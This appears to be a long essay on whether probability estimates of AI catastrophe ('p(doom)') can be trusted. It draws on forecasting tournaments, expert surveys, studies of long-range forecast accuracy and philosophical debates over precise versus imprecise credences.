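Narayanan and Kapoor say past cases can't supply a probability of extinction from AI because it has no reference class. They treat the usefulness of past cases as a matter of degree. Experience is a very good guide to coin tosses. For car accidents, the choice of data might change an estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has said that a Greek exit from the euro could be grouped with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Extinction from AI is harder still. People have proposed animal extinctions,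 the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of asteroids shows that scientists can sometimes estimate the risk of an event without precedent. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of observed small ones, and physicists can use nuclear test data to estimate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor say nothing similar exists for AI, because the unknowns concern technological progress and governance rather than a physical system. A reader of the essay added that astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids if people do nothing, but AI exists only if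 people build it. Nor is there a clear way to imagine AI companies carrying on without safety work, since a product that does what its owner wants is also easier to sell.

The remaining source of probabilities is judgement, and the estimates it produces vary widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which AI experts and forecasters with strong records spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The forecasters' median was 0.38%.

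Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an excellent record on other questions isn't enough reason to trust a forecaster. A record of calling elections correctly, they say, wouldn't make anyone believe the same forecaster about aliens landing next year. They also argue that a record is almost no help in telling whether someone overestimates the probability of rare events. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. By their calculation, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

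That number depends on the two people forecasting *different* events. If they answer the same questions, luck mostly cancels out when their scores are compared, and by the same reasoning about 80,000 questions are enough. If every question concerns an event whose true probability is below 1%, about 800 are enough. Exaggeration of small probabilities is therefore hard to detect, but not "empirically undetectable" as they claim. Their point about the aliens is stronger, because 800 questions about unlikely events in elections and epidemics would still show little about anyone's skill at judging superintelligent AI.

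Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development based on these numbers, and should prefer policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates. They make an exception for forecasts of milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects, because these resolve often enough for forecasters to build a track record. They describe their conclusion as empirical and say it could change. As of June 2026, the essay had no revision notice.

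The weakest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is the step from unreliable probability estimates to rejecting restrictions. One reader asked whether the same uncertainty means that a policy ought to help if the risk is high as well as if it is negligible. Their view that restrictions are likely to raise the risk is also a judgement made without an explicit model.

### Forecasts without a reference class

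A product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, replied that people can usefully forecast events with no clear reference class. On 11 December 2021 Metaculus published a question on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The crowd's probability was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Foreign Policy had written that Moscow probably wouldn't invade, and two weeks before the invasion Al Jazeera ran the headline "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine".

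This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a probability always needs a run of similar cases, but it is a weaker defence of probabilities for extinction. In the Russian case, troops were gathering at the border, the question was settled within eleven weeks, and Metaculus can score the crowd on many other political questions.

The reply also uses an invented example to show how numbers clarify a disagreement. A sceptic puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, and a worried colleague puts it at 10%. The sceptic gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise his estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand if it happened. His colleague thinks such an attack is 80% likely and would raise the 10% only to 10.2%. A listener can tell from these numbers that the two disagree about the next few years as well as about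 existential risk.

But the sceptic's numbers are incoherent. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk after it, gives 1 in 100,000, which is already ten times his total. Someone who favours numbers can point out that nobody would have caught the mistake if the sceptic had said "extremely unlikely" and "a bit less unlikely". A critic can point out that a forecasting professional made the mistake in an example meant to show the benefits of probabilities.

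The two sides disagree less about policy than they seem to. According to the reply, forecasts help governments mainly by identifying the events that would come before a catastrophe, and the details of the spread in p(doom) matter less. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones, so they could agree with most of that.

### Contested numbers in risk management

A different defence starts from what engineers and doctors already do. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2024), Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher and former academic director of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The piece grew out of a 2023 preprint he wrote with Matthew Connolly, and it answers a *Nature* editorial from that year that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. It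 also bears directly on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Price says the probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that experts have to extract them from qualitative assessments. He sees no alternative when a choice is unavoidable.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions, two of which ended in disaster. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing even one shuttle in 135 flights would have been about 1 in 740. The engineers' judgement was far better, even though they had no large statistical trials to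 rely on.

They did have a mechanism, however. Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals on the booster rockets, feared that the seals would fail in freezing weather. The night before the launch they showed their managers the data. The managers agreed to recommend a delay, but reversed themselves after NASA officials objected. The case supports listening to experts who can explain how a failure would happen. It gives much less support for relying on a number offered without an explanation. Price concedes that it was unusually clear who the experts were, since the engineers had designed the part.

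Price also suggests a safety target based on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He treats this rate as a very crude upper bound on an acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. A limit that low would seem to prohibit almost any activity that somebody has linked to extinction. He answers that this objection isn't relevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". But Narayanan and Kapoor say those probabilities have no basis.

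Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Price mainly about who bears the burden of proof. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on how institutions treat errors. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing heart attacks, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price wants people to treat AI as the emergency room treats chest pain. Narayanan and Kapoor treat a restriction more as a court treats a conviction, and put the burden on those who want to limit freedom. Each comparison fits some measures better than others. A hospital will test a patient on slight suspicion, but it needs stronger evidence to operate. In the same way, a weakly supported probability might justify a government in funding research or requiring companies to report accidents, but not in banning a technology.

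### The critical-rationalist objection

Critical rationalists make a more radical objection. They follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people propose explanations and criticise them. Credences have no part in that process. One of them, Vaden Masrani, does research on Bayesian methods in machine learning, so he has no quarrel with the mathematics. Masrani, in *Probabilities Without Measurements*, objects to probabilities with no data behind them, and he starts from Popper's argument that nobody can predict the course of history:

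1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Masrani extends this to probabilities. Giving an outcome a 10% chance means spreading probability over a set of possible events, and nobody knows what that set contains when the events depend on future discoveries. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in *The Precipice*, and Masrani concludes that such a figure can't be knowledge. The argument doesn't apply to conditional predictions of the form "if Y happens, then X will happen".

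Masrani's correspondent Mauricio replied in *Human Decision Making* that the extension doesn't follow, because people who can't predict most of what will happen still know some things relevant to it, and a probability can reflect that knowledge. Masrani accepted that he had explained the step poorly. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* he limits it to events that depend on future knowledge, such as superintelligent AI and the mass starvation that Malthus predicted, and excludes comets and volcanic eruptions.

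Even this narrower claim is too strong, because some discoveries have a reference class. Nobody knows whether a new drug works until its trials are over, but roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, and investors sensibly use that frequency. Superintelligent AI may have no reference class, as Narayanan and Kapoor object, but their objection depends on the details of that case rather than on a proof about all future knowledge.

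Masrani also argues that a credence can't replace an argument. In *The Precipice*, Ord starts from the expert community's overall view that there is about a one in two chance of AI agents that outperform humans at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines replying that he is an expert too, and that he puts the chance at 0.00001%. Neither would learn anything from the other, and any number could be defended this way.

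He doesn't think a good record helps, because it measures how reliable the forecaster's confidence is, not how likely a future event is. Scott Alexander gave 80% to 37 of his predictions for 2019, and 31 came true. That shows that his confidence is reliable, but a few hundred pub quiz questions would have shown the same thing without having to wait for the outcomes.

This is right about what a record measures, but a reliable forecaster is still worth consulting. If Alexander's 80% claims come true about 80% of the time and his next one resembles them, someone who knows nothing else about it has good reason to rely on it. Mauricio says that credences can also draw on arguments, causal knowledge, loosely similar cases and impressions that nobody has written down, and that ignoring these means claiming ignorance where people have some knowledge. A few days later he added a correction, saying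 he had learned that in Tetlock's research the accuracy of expert predictions fell towards chance about five years out. This undermined his optimism about long-range forecasts of technology.

In *Simple refutation of the 'Bayesian' philosophy of science*, the physicist David Deutsch, a prominent advocate of Popper's philosophy, gives a shorter argument against credences in science. He points out that "the sun is powered by nuclear fusion" explains something, while "the sun is not powered by nuclear fusion" explains nothing. If a theory had an amount q of whatever science tries to maximise, its negation would have none. But if q were a probability, its negation would have 1 − q. This is a good reason to deny that scientists are simply trying to raise the probability of their theories, but it doesn't show that probabilities are useless for decisions. "AI will not cause a catastrophe" explains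 nothing either, but a minister still has reason to care how likely it is.

Richard Ngo takes a position between the two camps in *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, a post on LessWrong. He thinks Bayesian reasoning works when people already have all the relevant hypotheses and only need to choose between them, as in betting, but that most scientific work consists of constructing the hypotheses. If every physics PhD had supplied even one bit of evidence about how to unify quantum physics and general relativity, enough to rule out half of the possibilities, physicists would have unified them long ago. He criticises Popper's followers for rejecting too much, including induction. But he thinks public discussion makes little progress unless people distinguish credences based on rigorous models from those based on vague speculation.

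### Who has to accept the number

A researcher deciding whether to leave her job and work on AI safety can use evidence that nobody else can check, such as her impressions of the people building the systems, because she only needs to convince herself. A published probability has to persuade readers who don't share her prior, and they need a count, a model or a likelihood that they can examine.

Public statements of p(doom) often blur the two. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, puts his at between 10% and 20%, but also said that anyone estimating such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another pioneer, also calls any estimate a wild guess, yet he considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These statements are consistent as descriptions of what the two men believe, but a voter deciding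 whom to believe has only their reputations to go on.

Forecasters can publish more than this without having a tested model. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance of a deadly AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The experts wrote down their reasons, and optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. People with very different starting points can share this view, as they can share the factor of 27 for the coin. But the fivefold difference is a matter of judgement, so outsiders cannot recompute it as they can the 27.

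The standard a public claim has to meet therefore depends on what the speaker wants from the audience. A founder who says "20%" to explain why he left a laboratory is reporting his odds, and listeners have no reason to demand a reference class. If he says "20%" to a legislature to justify a law that binds people who would say 0.1%, he is asking them to accept his number in place of their own, and they are entitled to see how he got it.

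## How accurate unmodelled probabilities have been

A legislator who can't see how someone arrived at "20%" might still accept the number if people who forecast that way are usually right. Researchers have graded such forecasters since the 1980s, mostly on questions unrelated to AI. Unmodelled probabilities have done better than a sceptic would expect on political events a few months away, but their record on events decades away is thinner and more mixed. Nobody has a record for AI catastrophe, so how far these results apply depends largely on how closely the graded questions resemble those about AI.

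### What rounding costs

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tests whether exact numbers carry more information than words. It opens with an example from 1961, when the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the Bay of Pigs invasion had about a 30% chance of bringing down Fidel Castro. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean that the odds were good.

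The data came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would set off a nuclear bomb before a given date. They could use any method. Each year the project named the top 2% *superforecasters*, who mostly approached each question individually and drew on many kinds of information. Most of the forecasts were therefore presumably unmodelled probabilities.

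Friedman and colleagues rounded each forecast to the midpoint of the range that a vaguer expression would cover. If an analyst can report only low, moderate or high confidence, for example, the scale has three equal bins, and a forecast of 95% becomes 83.3%. They then measured how much the rounding increased the forecasters' Brier scores (lower is better). The table gives the average increase.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
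|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bins (verbs such as "we assess") | 31% | 15% | 562% |
| 3 bins (confidence levels) | 12% | 6% | 236% |
| 7 equal bins ("unlikely", "even chance" and so on) | 2% | 0.5% | 40% |
| 7 unequal bins (official American wording, 2015) | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6% |

The superforecasters' percentage losses look very large because their original penalties were so small. They often gave probabilities close to 0 or 100% and turned out to be right. If an event happens, a forecast of 95% gets a penalty of 0.0025 and a forecast of 83.3% gets 0.028, eleven times as much. On the median question, rounding to three bins raised the superforecasters' penalty by 55%, which is still a lot.

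This is good evidence against the complaint that putting a number on a complicated political event is only false precision, but it doesn't support unlimited precision. Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of equal bins into which they could round a person's forecasts without a statistically detectable loss of accuracy. For the average superforecaster it was about 11 bins, each roughly 9 percentage points wide. The method was deliberately cautious and may understate what the best forecasters can do, but the result doesn't justify a p(doom) as precise as 17.42%.

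Training and the number of questions a person had answered predicted who could use fine distinctions in probability better than education, numeracy and cognitive style, which predicted almost nothing. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that a training module of less than an hour improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6 to 11%.

The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed. Friedman and colleagues found similar results for the shorter and longer horizons within their data, but they say they don't know whether the results hold for forecasts over several years. Their questions are much more like whether a government will pass an AI law by the spring than whether humanity will be extinct by 2100.

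Extinction forecasts also tend to be small numbers, where precision helped least. When the volunteers gave a probability between 0 and 14%, rounding it to the middle of that range slightly improved the median score, and it improved scores more under a rule that punishes confident mistakes harder. Superforecasters were the exception, since rounding their small numbers lost real information. Someone who insists that the risk of extinction is 0.4% and not 3% is therefore claiming a skill that most of the volunteers didn't have, on a much harder question.

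### Ten and twenty-five years ahead

Old long-range forecasts are hard to grade, partly because people rarely attached numbers to their confidence, there is usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, and forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate (*How feasible is long-range forecasting*). Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, graded one of the few sets with numbers. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked people for the chance that each of about twenty countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about 40 possible secessions and border changes. Thirteen people made forecasts in the first round and 34 in the second, spending about a minute on each country.

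India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Tetlock had asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both rounds, so the answer was yes for 5 of the 42 questions (12%) over 25 years. People who had studied nuclear weapons professionally averaged a Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for the other forecasters. The specialists were wrong 15 of the 66 times they put the chance for a country above 50%, and the others were wrong 37 of 83 times.

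Splitting the Brier score into parts shows where the specialists' advantage came from:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution.

The uncertainty term depends only on how often the events happen, so no forecaster can change it. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't. The specialists' score was 0.002 (calibration error) + 0.078 (uncertainty) − 0.046 (resolution), and the others' was about 0.003 + 0.076 − 0.023. Both groups were almost perfectly calibrated, but the specialists had twice the resolution. Someone who gave every country 12% over 25 years would also have been well calibrated, but those forecasts would not have helped a government decide which countries to watch.

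Specialist knowledge didn't help with forecasts about borders. Specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference well within chance, and errors grew 2.5 times as fast with the time horizon as they did for nuclear weapons. Both groups beat a formula that gave every case the true average frequency, which nobody could have known in 1997. A plausible explanation for the contrast with nuclear weapons is that a bomb programme needs reactors or enrichment plants, which take years to build and which specialists know how to look for, while borders change after wars and political collapses, which come with less warning.

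In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock and colleagues say that the study undercuts the common claim that specialists can hardly beat well-informed generalists. But they acknowledge that the test was favourable. They chose slow-moving variables to give forecasters a chance, and they attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Questions about which countries will be able to make advanced AI chips in 2040 might be similar, because factories and supply chains grow slowly, which gives a specialist something to work from.

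Tetlock and colleagues also asked about nuclear war, which is much closer to an AI catastrophe because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the probability of nuclear war in the next 25 years at 11% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 18%. There was no nuclear war, so the specialists scored better. That isn't much of an achievement, because a forecast of zero would have scored better still. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if a war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists did worse than the others.

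Each year without an AI catastrophe gives the best score for that year to whoever assigned catastrophe the lowest probability, whether that person understands AI or has never worried about it. A run of good scores on an event that hasn't happened is therefore weak evidence of skill.

The forecasters' general outlook also mattered a great deal for nuclear war. Those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave higher probabilities of war, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.77 depending on the period, but not of proliferation, where the correlation was zero. Their views on deterrence mattered only for war, where they had no precedents or visible preparations to look at, as they did for proliferation. With only 34 people this is suggestive at best, but it fits the dispute over p(doom).

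Many forecasters also adjusted their probabilities poorly for longer periods. If the chance of an event is 10% in each five-year period, and the periods are independent, the chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Most people who gave 10% or more for the first five years raised their figures for 10 and 25 years by less than this calculation requires. A risk need not stay constant, however. Someone who gives a 10% chance of AI catastrophe within five years and 15% within 25 implies a chance of under 6% over the last 20 years, given that humanity survives the first five. She may have a good reason, such as thinking that the danger lies in the transition to advanced AI, but an interviewer should check that she noticed this implication.

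### The tournament on existential risk

The largest attempt to apply these methods to extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Narayanan and Kapoor cited when they attacked such numbers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it ran from June to October 2022, and its superforecasters had earned their good records over short periods. The 80 experts on the various risks and 89 superforecasters answered 172 questions. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with the economist who led the project, reports that superforecasters gave a 1% probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and experts gave 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 0.38% and 3%, a proportionally wider gap.

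Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion didn't close these gaps, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. This makes it harder to rely on skilled judgement without an explanation, because both groups had a claim to skill. A reader needs a reason to prefer one group, and the obvious reason would be that it had done better on questions with known answers.

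The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 of 172 questions that could be checked by September 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had done so by more. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
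| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, partly because the experts expected too much change in climate technology. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. So the experts' success on AI may come partly from a general tendency to expect rapid change in their own fields, which happened to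 be right for AI, and not only from a better understanding of it.

The four AI results are also not independent evidence. Most of them probably came about because language models improved faster after 2022 than almost anyone had expected.

Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The Institute explains this partly by the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or slow trends that continued. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend line. An unmodelled forecast from a panel of experts is therefore not obviously better than extending the current trend, at least for questions where there is a trend to extend.

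Short-run accuracy also had no detectable link with views about extinction. The most and least accurate forecasters held similar opinions about long-term risks, and the correlations were close to zero. Short-run accuracy is therefore almost no help in choosing between the estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

The superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress might show that their risk figure is too low, if they thought the risk was small because they expected slow progress. In the Institute's other work, the median expert put the risk at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who holds those two figures and raises the probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60% should raise her overall figure from 3.6% to 6.8%. That is less than a doubling, while the superforecasters' and AI experts' figures in the tournament differed by almost a factor of eight. Most of their disagreement must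 be about what advanced AI would do, which benchmark scores don't measure.

The underestimates have continued in newer forecasts. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, who answer new questions roughly every month. In the 2026 results, the panel's median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, was 14%, but AI systems reached 33%. Because these questions are about AI and resolve quickly, they are the best available test of whether experts can forecast the technology, though they are about what AI can do rather than whether people can control it.

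The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### The same question in other words

A person with a stable probability in mind should give roughly the same answer when someone rewords the question. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, tested this in 2023 by asking about full automation in two ways. The researchers' median date was 2047 for AI that can match humans on all tasks and 2116 for AI that can fully automate human labour. The post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites this result as evidence that the researchers weren't thinking carefully.

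The researchers' two dates are 69 years apart, even though jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The word "tasks" may have made them think of tests and benchmarks, while "labour" made them think of plumbers, nurses and the whole economy. It is less likely that they expected employers to be slow to replace people, because the second question was also about what AI would be *able* to do.

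This bears on AI safety more directly than the political tournaments do, because AI researchers were answering questions about AI. They also differ from the volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, who answered many questions and saw how they had done. Researchers who fill in a survey usually never learn their scores. Knowing how to build AI systems evidently isn't enough to make a person's dates consistent.

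The same survey asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared the answers of 1,321 AI researchers with those of 241 language models from 33 developers. He asked each model the researchers' question word for word, five times at every reasoning setting the model offered.

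The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0 to 70%. Their median was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. A journalist could therefore accurately report the researchers' estimate of the risk as either 5% or 16%. The models' median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%.

The models agreed with one another much more than the researchers did, but Kauk doesn't take this as a sign that the models know more, and he is surely right. The models learned from overlapping text, which may well include the published results of this survey, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Their agreement probably reflects an average of what people have written, shaped further by the developers' later training. Models released after early March 2026 agreed with one another more closely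 than earlier ones, but their estimates were no higher, as one would expect if the newer models shared more of their training data. Kauk notes that more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. He leaves open whether this reflects any understanding the models have of their own abilities.

Researchers who have read the same essays and talk to one another may converge on a p(doom) without having independent reasons for it. Averaging many forecasts improved accuracy in Tetlock's long-range study and in the tournament because it cancels mistakes that people make independently. If an argument that everyone has read raises every estimate by ten points too much, the average is also ten points too high, however many estimates it includes.

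### When to trust a judgement that nobody can explain

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, and his fellow psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgements were often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that good intuition has two requirements. The environment has to be regular enough that the signs a person notices go reliably with particular outcomes, and the person needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. An experienced fire commander has usually had both. A person picking stocks gets plenty of feedback, but prices are too irregular for him to learn much from it. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether his intuition is any good.

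A slightly more generous test comes from work on unawareness, which means not having conceived of some relevant possibilities. Under this test, an intuitive verdict is acceptable if the person deeply understands the mechanisms that produce the outcome, or if similar judgements have consistently succeeded in similar cases. A structural engineer can say that a new footbridge will hold without having seen that design tested, because she understands loads and steel. This test suits Tetlock's nuclear specialists better than Kahneman and Klein's does, because theirs depends on quick feedback, which nobody gets on a 25-year forecast.

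Some questions in AI safety pass both tests. An engineer who has attacked fifty safety filters is worth believing when she says a new one will fail within a day, even if she can't say exactly why. She finds out within hours whether she was right, and filters have much in common. Her judgement is worth less when a company builds a filter on a new principle. The same goes for a researcher who predicts that a training method won't work on a small model. Whether a parliament will pass an AI bill this year is a political question close to those in the Good Judgment Project, so a superforecaster's probability deserves weight even without an explanation.

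Forecasters get fast, clear feedback on benchmark forecasts, but so far those forecasts have underestimated progress. Forecasters can learn from this, though they should learn to distrust judgements that fall below the trend line before relying on their own judgement to improve on the trend. It is harder to say how well they can learn to forecast accidents. Whether an AI company will report a serious loss of control by next December has a definite answer, but last year's cases are a weak guide because AI systems and companies' reasons for reporting both change quickly.

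Claims that a measure would reduce the risk of catastrophe have much weaker support. The studies above graded people on predicting what would happen, not on predicting what an action would change. Someone can be excellent at judging whether a testing law will pass and have no idea whether it would make a disaster less likely, because they see only what happens with the law or what happens without it. A doctor has the same difficulty with a single patient who recovers after taking a pill. Medicine dealt with this by comparing groups of patients, but nobody can compare groups of civilisations.

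Forecasts of extinction by 2100 fail every version of the test. No one gets feedback on them or has a record of success in similar cases, and nobody understands the mechanisms of superintelligent AI as engineers understand steel. The best objection is that superforecasters gave useful probabilities about the war in Ukraine without listing every way it might go. But the possibilities they left out were mostly variations on familiar ones, such as a different general or a different month for an offensive. The possibilities people have failed to imagine about superintelligence could be of a different kind, and could make the outcome far better or far worse. The objection does hold for the familiar parts of the problem, such as how governments respond to a frightening accident or whether companies keep an agreement when a rival breaks it. Someone with a good record of forecasting politics probably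 has better intuitions about those than most AI researchers do.

A person who fails the test can still give a probability, but failing limits how far other people should defer to her. A minister who has studied the arguments and arrived at 10% has no strong reason to replace it with the superforecasters' 0.38%, however good their record on elections, or with the 50% of a researcher who has spent ten years on the problem and can't say what would change his mind.

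## Single numbers, ranges and other ways to state uncertainty

Scott Alexander accepts that a probability doesn't show how much the person giving it knows. Some philosophers think that a person with thin evidence should therefore have a range instead of a single number. Others would keep the number and also say how easily it might change. Many official bodies and companies express uncertainty in words, which also has problems.

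### The coin and the urn

A coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. An urn contains 100 balls, each black or white, and nobody knows how many are black. Most people would give a probability of 0.5 both to heads on the next toss and to drawing a black ball, although they have a thousand tosses to go on for the coin and only the lack of any reason to expect one colour more than the other for the urn.

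In 1921, the economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence its *weight*. The *balance* of the evidence is how far it favours one side. The coin and the urn have the same balance but very different weights, and a single credence of 0.5 shows only the balance.

The philosopher James Joyce thinks the urn calls for an *imprecise credence*, a set of probability functions with no single one picked out as right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact opinions, and the person believes whatever all the members agree on. Every member gives 0.5 for the coin, but their probabilities for the urn cover everything from 0 to 1. When new evidence arrives, each member updates in the ordinary way.

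Joyce calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". The philosopher Adam Elga, who disagrees with Joyce, gives an example of such evidence. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? On Joyce's view, a bigger brain or a faster computer wouldn't help anyone choose between 18%, 54% and 91%, because the evidence is too unspecific to favour any of them.

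Defenders of single numbers can answer that someone who knows nothing should spread her credence evenly over the possibilities, but the result often depends on how she describes them. Suppose all she knows is that the length of task AI systems can do doubles every 4 to 12 months. If she spreads her credence evenly over the doubling time, she gives a 25% chance that it is under 6 months. If she instead spreads it evenly over the number of doublings a year, which is between one and three, she gives a 50% chance to more than two, which is the same claim. If she states her uncertainty as a set of probability distributions, she can include both.

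A set of probability functions contains more information than the range it covers. In the first section's model, the chance of a permanent AI takeover was the product of three numbers, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5. Suppose a researcher accepts the 0.5s but thinks the middle number, the chance that the company loses control of its system, could be anything from 0.04 to 0.6. Her chance of a takeover then runs from 1% to 15%. If a testing law would halve any value of the middle number, her chance with the law runs from 0.5% to 7.5%. The law halves the risk under every probability function in her set, so she is sure that it helps, though unsure by how many percentage points. The two ranges alone don't show that she is sure, because they overlap.

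Ranges also explain a common pattern of choices, which the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that red is more probable than blue, and the second implies the opposite, since yellow is in both options. The chance of red is exactly 1/3 and that of "blue or yellow" is exactly 2/3, while the chance of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. A range allows for this difference, and these people prefer bets with known odds.

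*Shady Gambles* (2008), a blog post that defends precise credences, suggests a rival explanation, that people refuse bets on subjects they know nothing about because they fear that the person offering the bet knows more. Someone with a credence of 0.5 ought to like a bet that loses $10 or wins $15, but she should ask why a stranger is offering it. This explains a lot of sensible caution, such as a minister's when a company that knows its own AI system far better than she does proposes a deal. It explains less well why people avoid betting on an urn with an unknown mixture when they may choose the colour, because then nobody can have rigged the mixture against them.

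### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person never has a range, because no sensible rule tells her how to act on it. He imagines offering someone two bets on a claim H, such as "it will rain tomorrow":

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

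He offers Bet B immediately after she decides on Bet A. She knows all this in advance, she cares only about money, and she will learn nothing about H in between. If she takes both bets, she gains $5 for certain.

A person with a precise credence p expects to gain 15 − 25p dollars from Bet A and 25p − 10 from Bet B. Bet A is worth taking if p is below 0.6, and Bet B is worth taking if p is above 0.4. At least one of these is true for any p, so she never refuses both.

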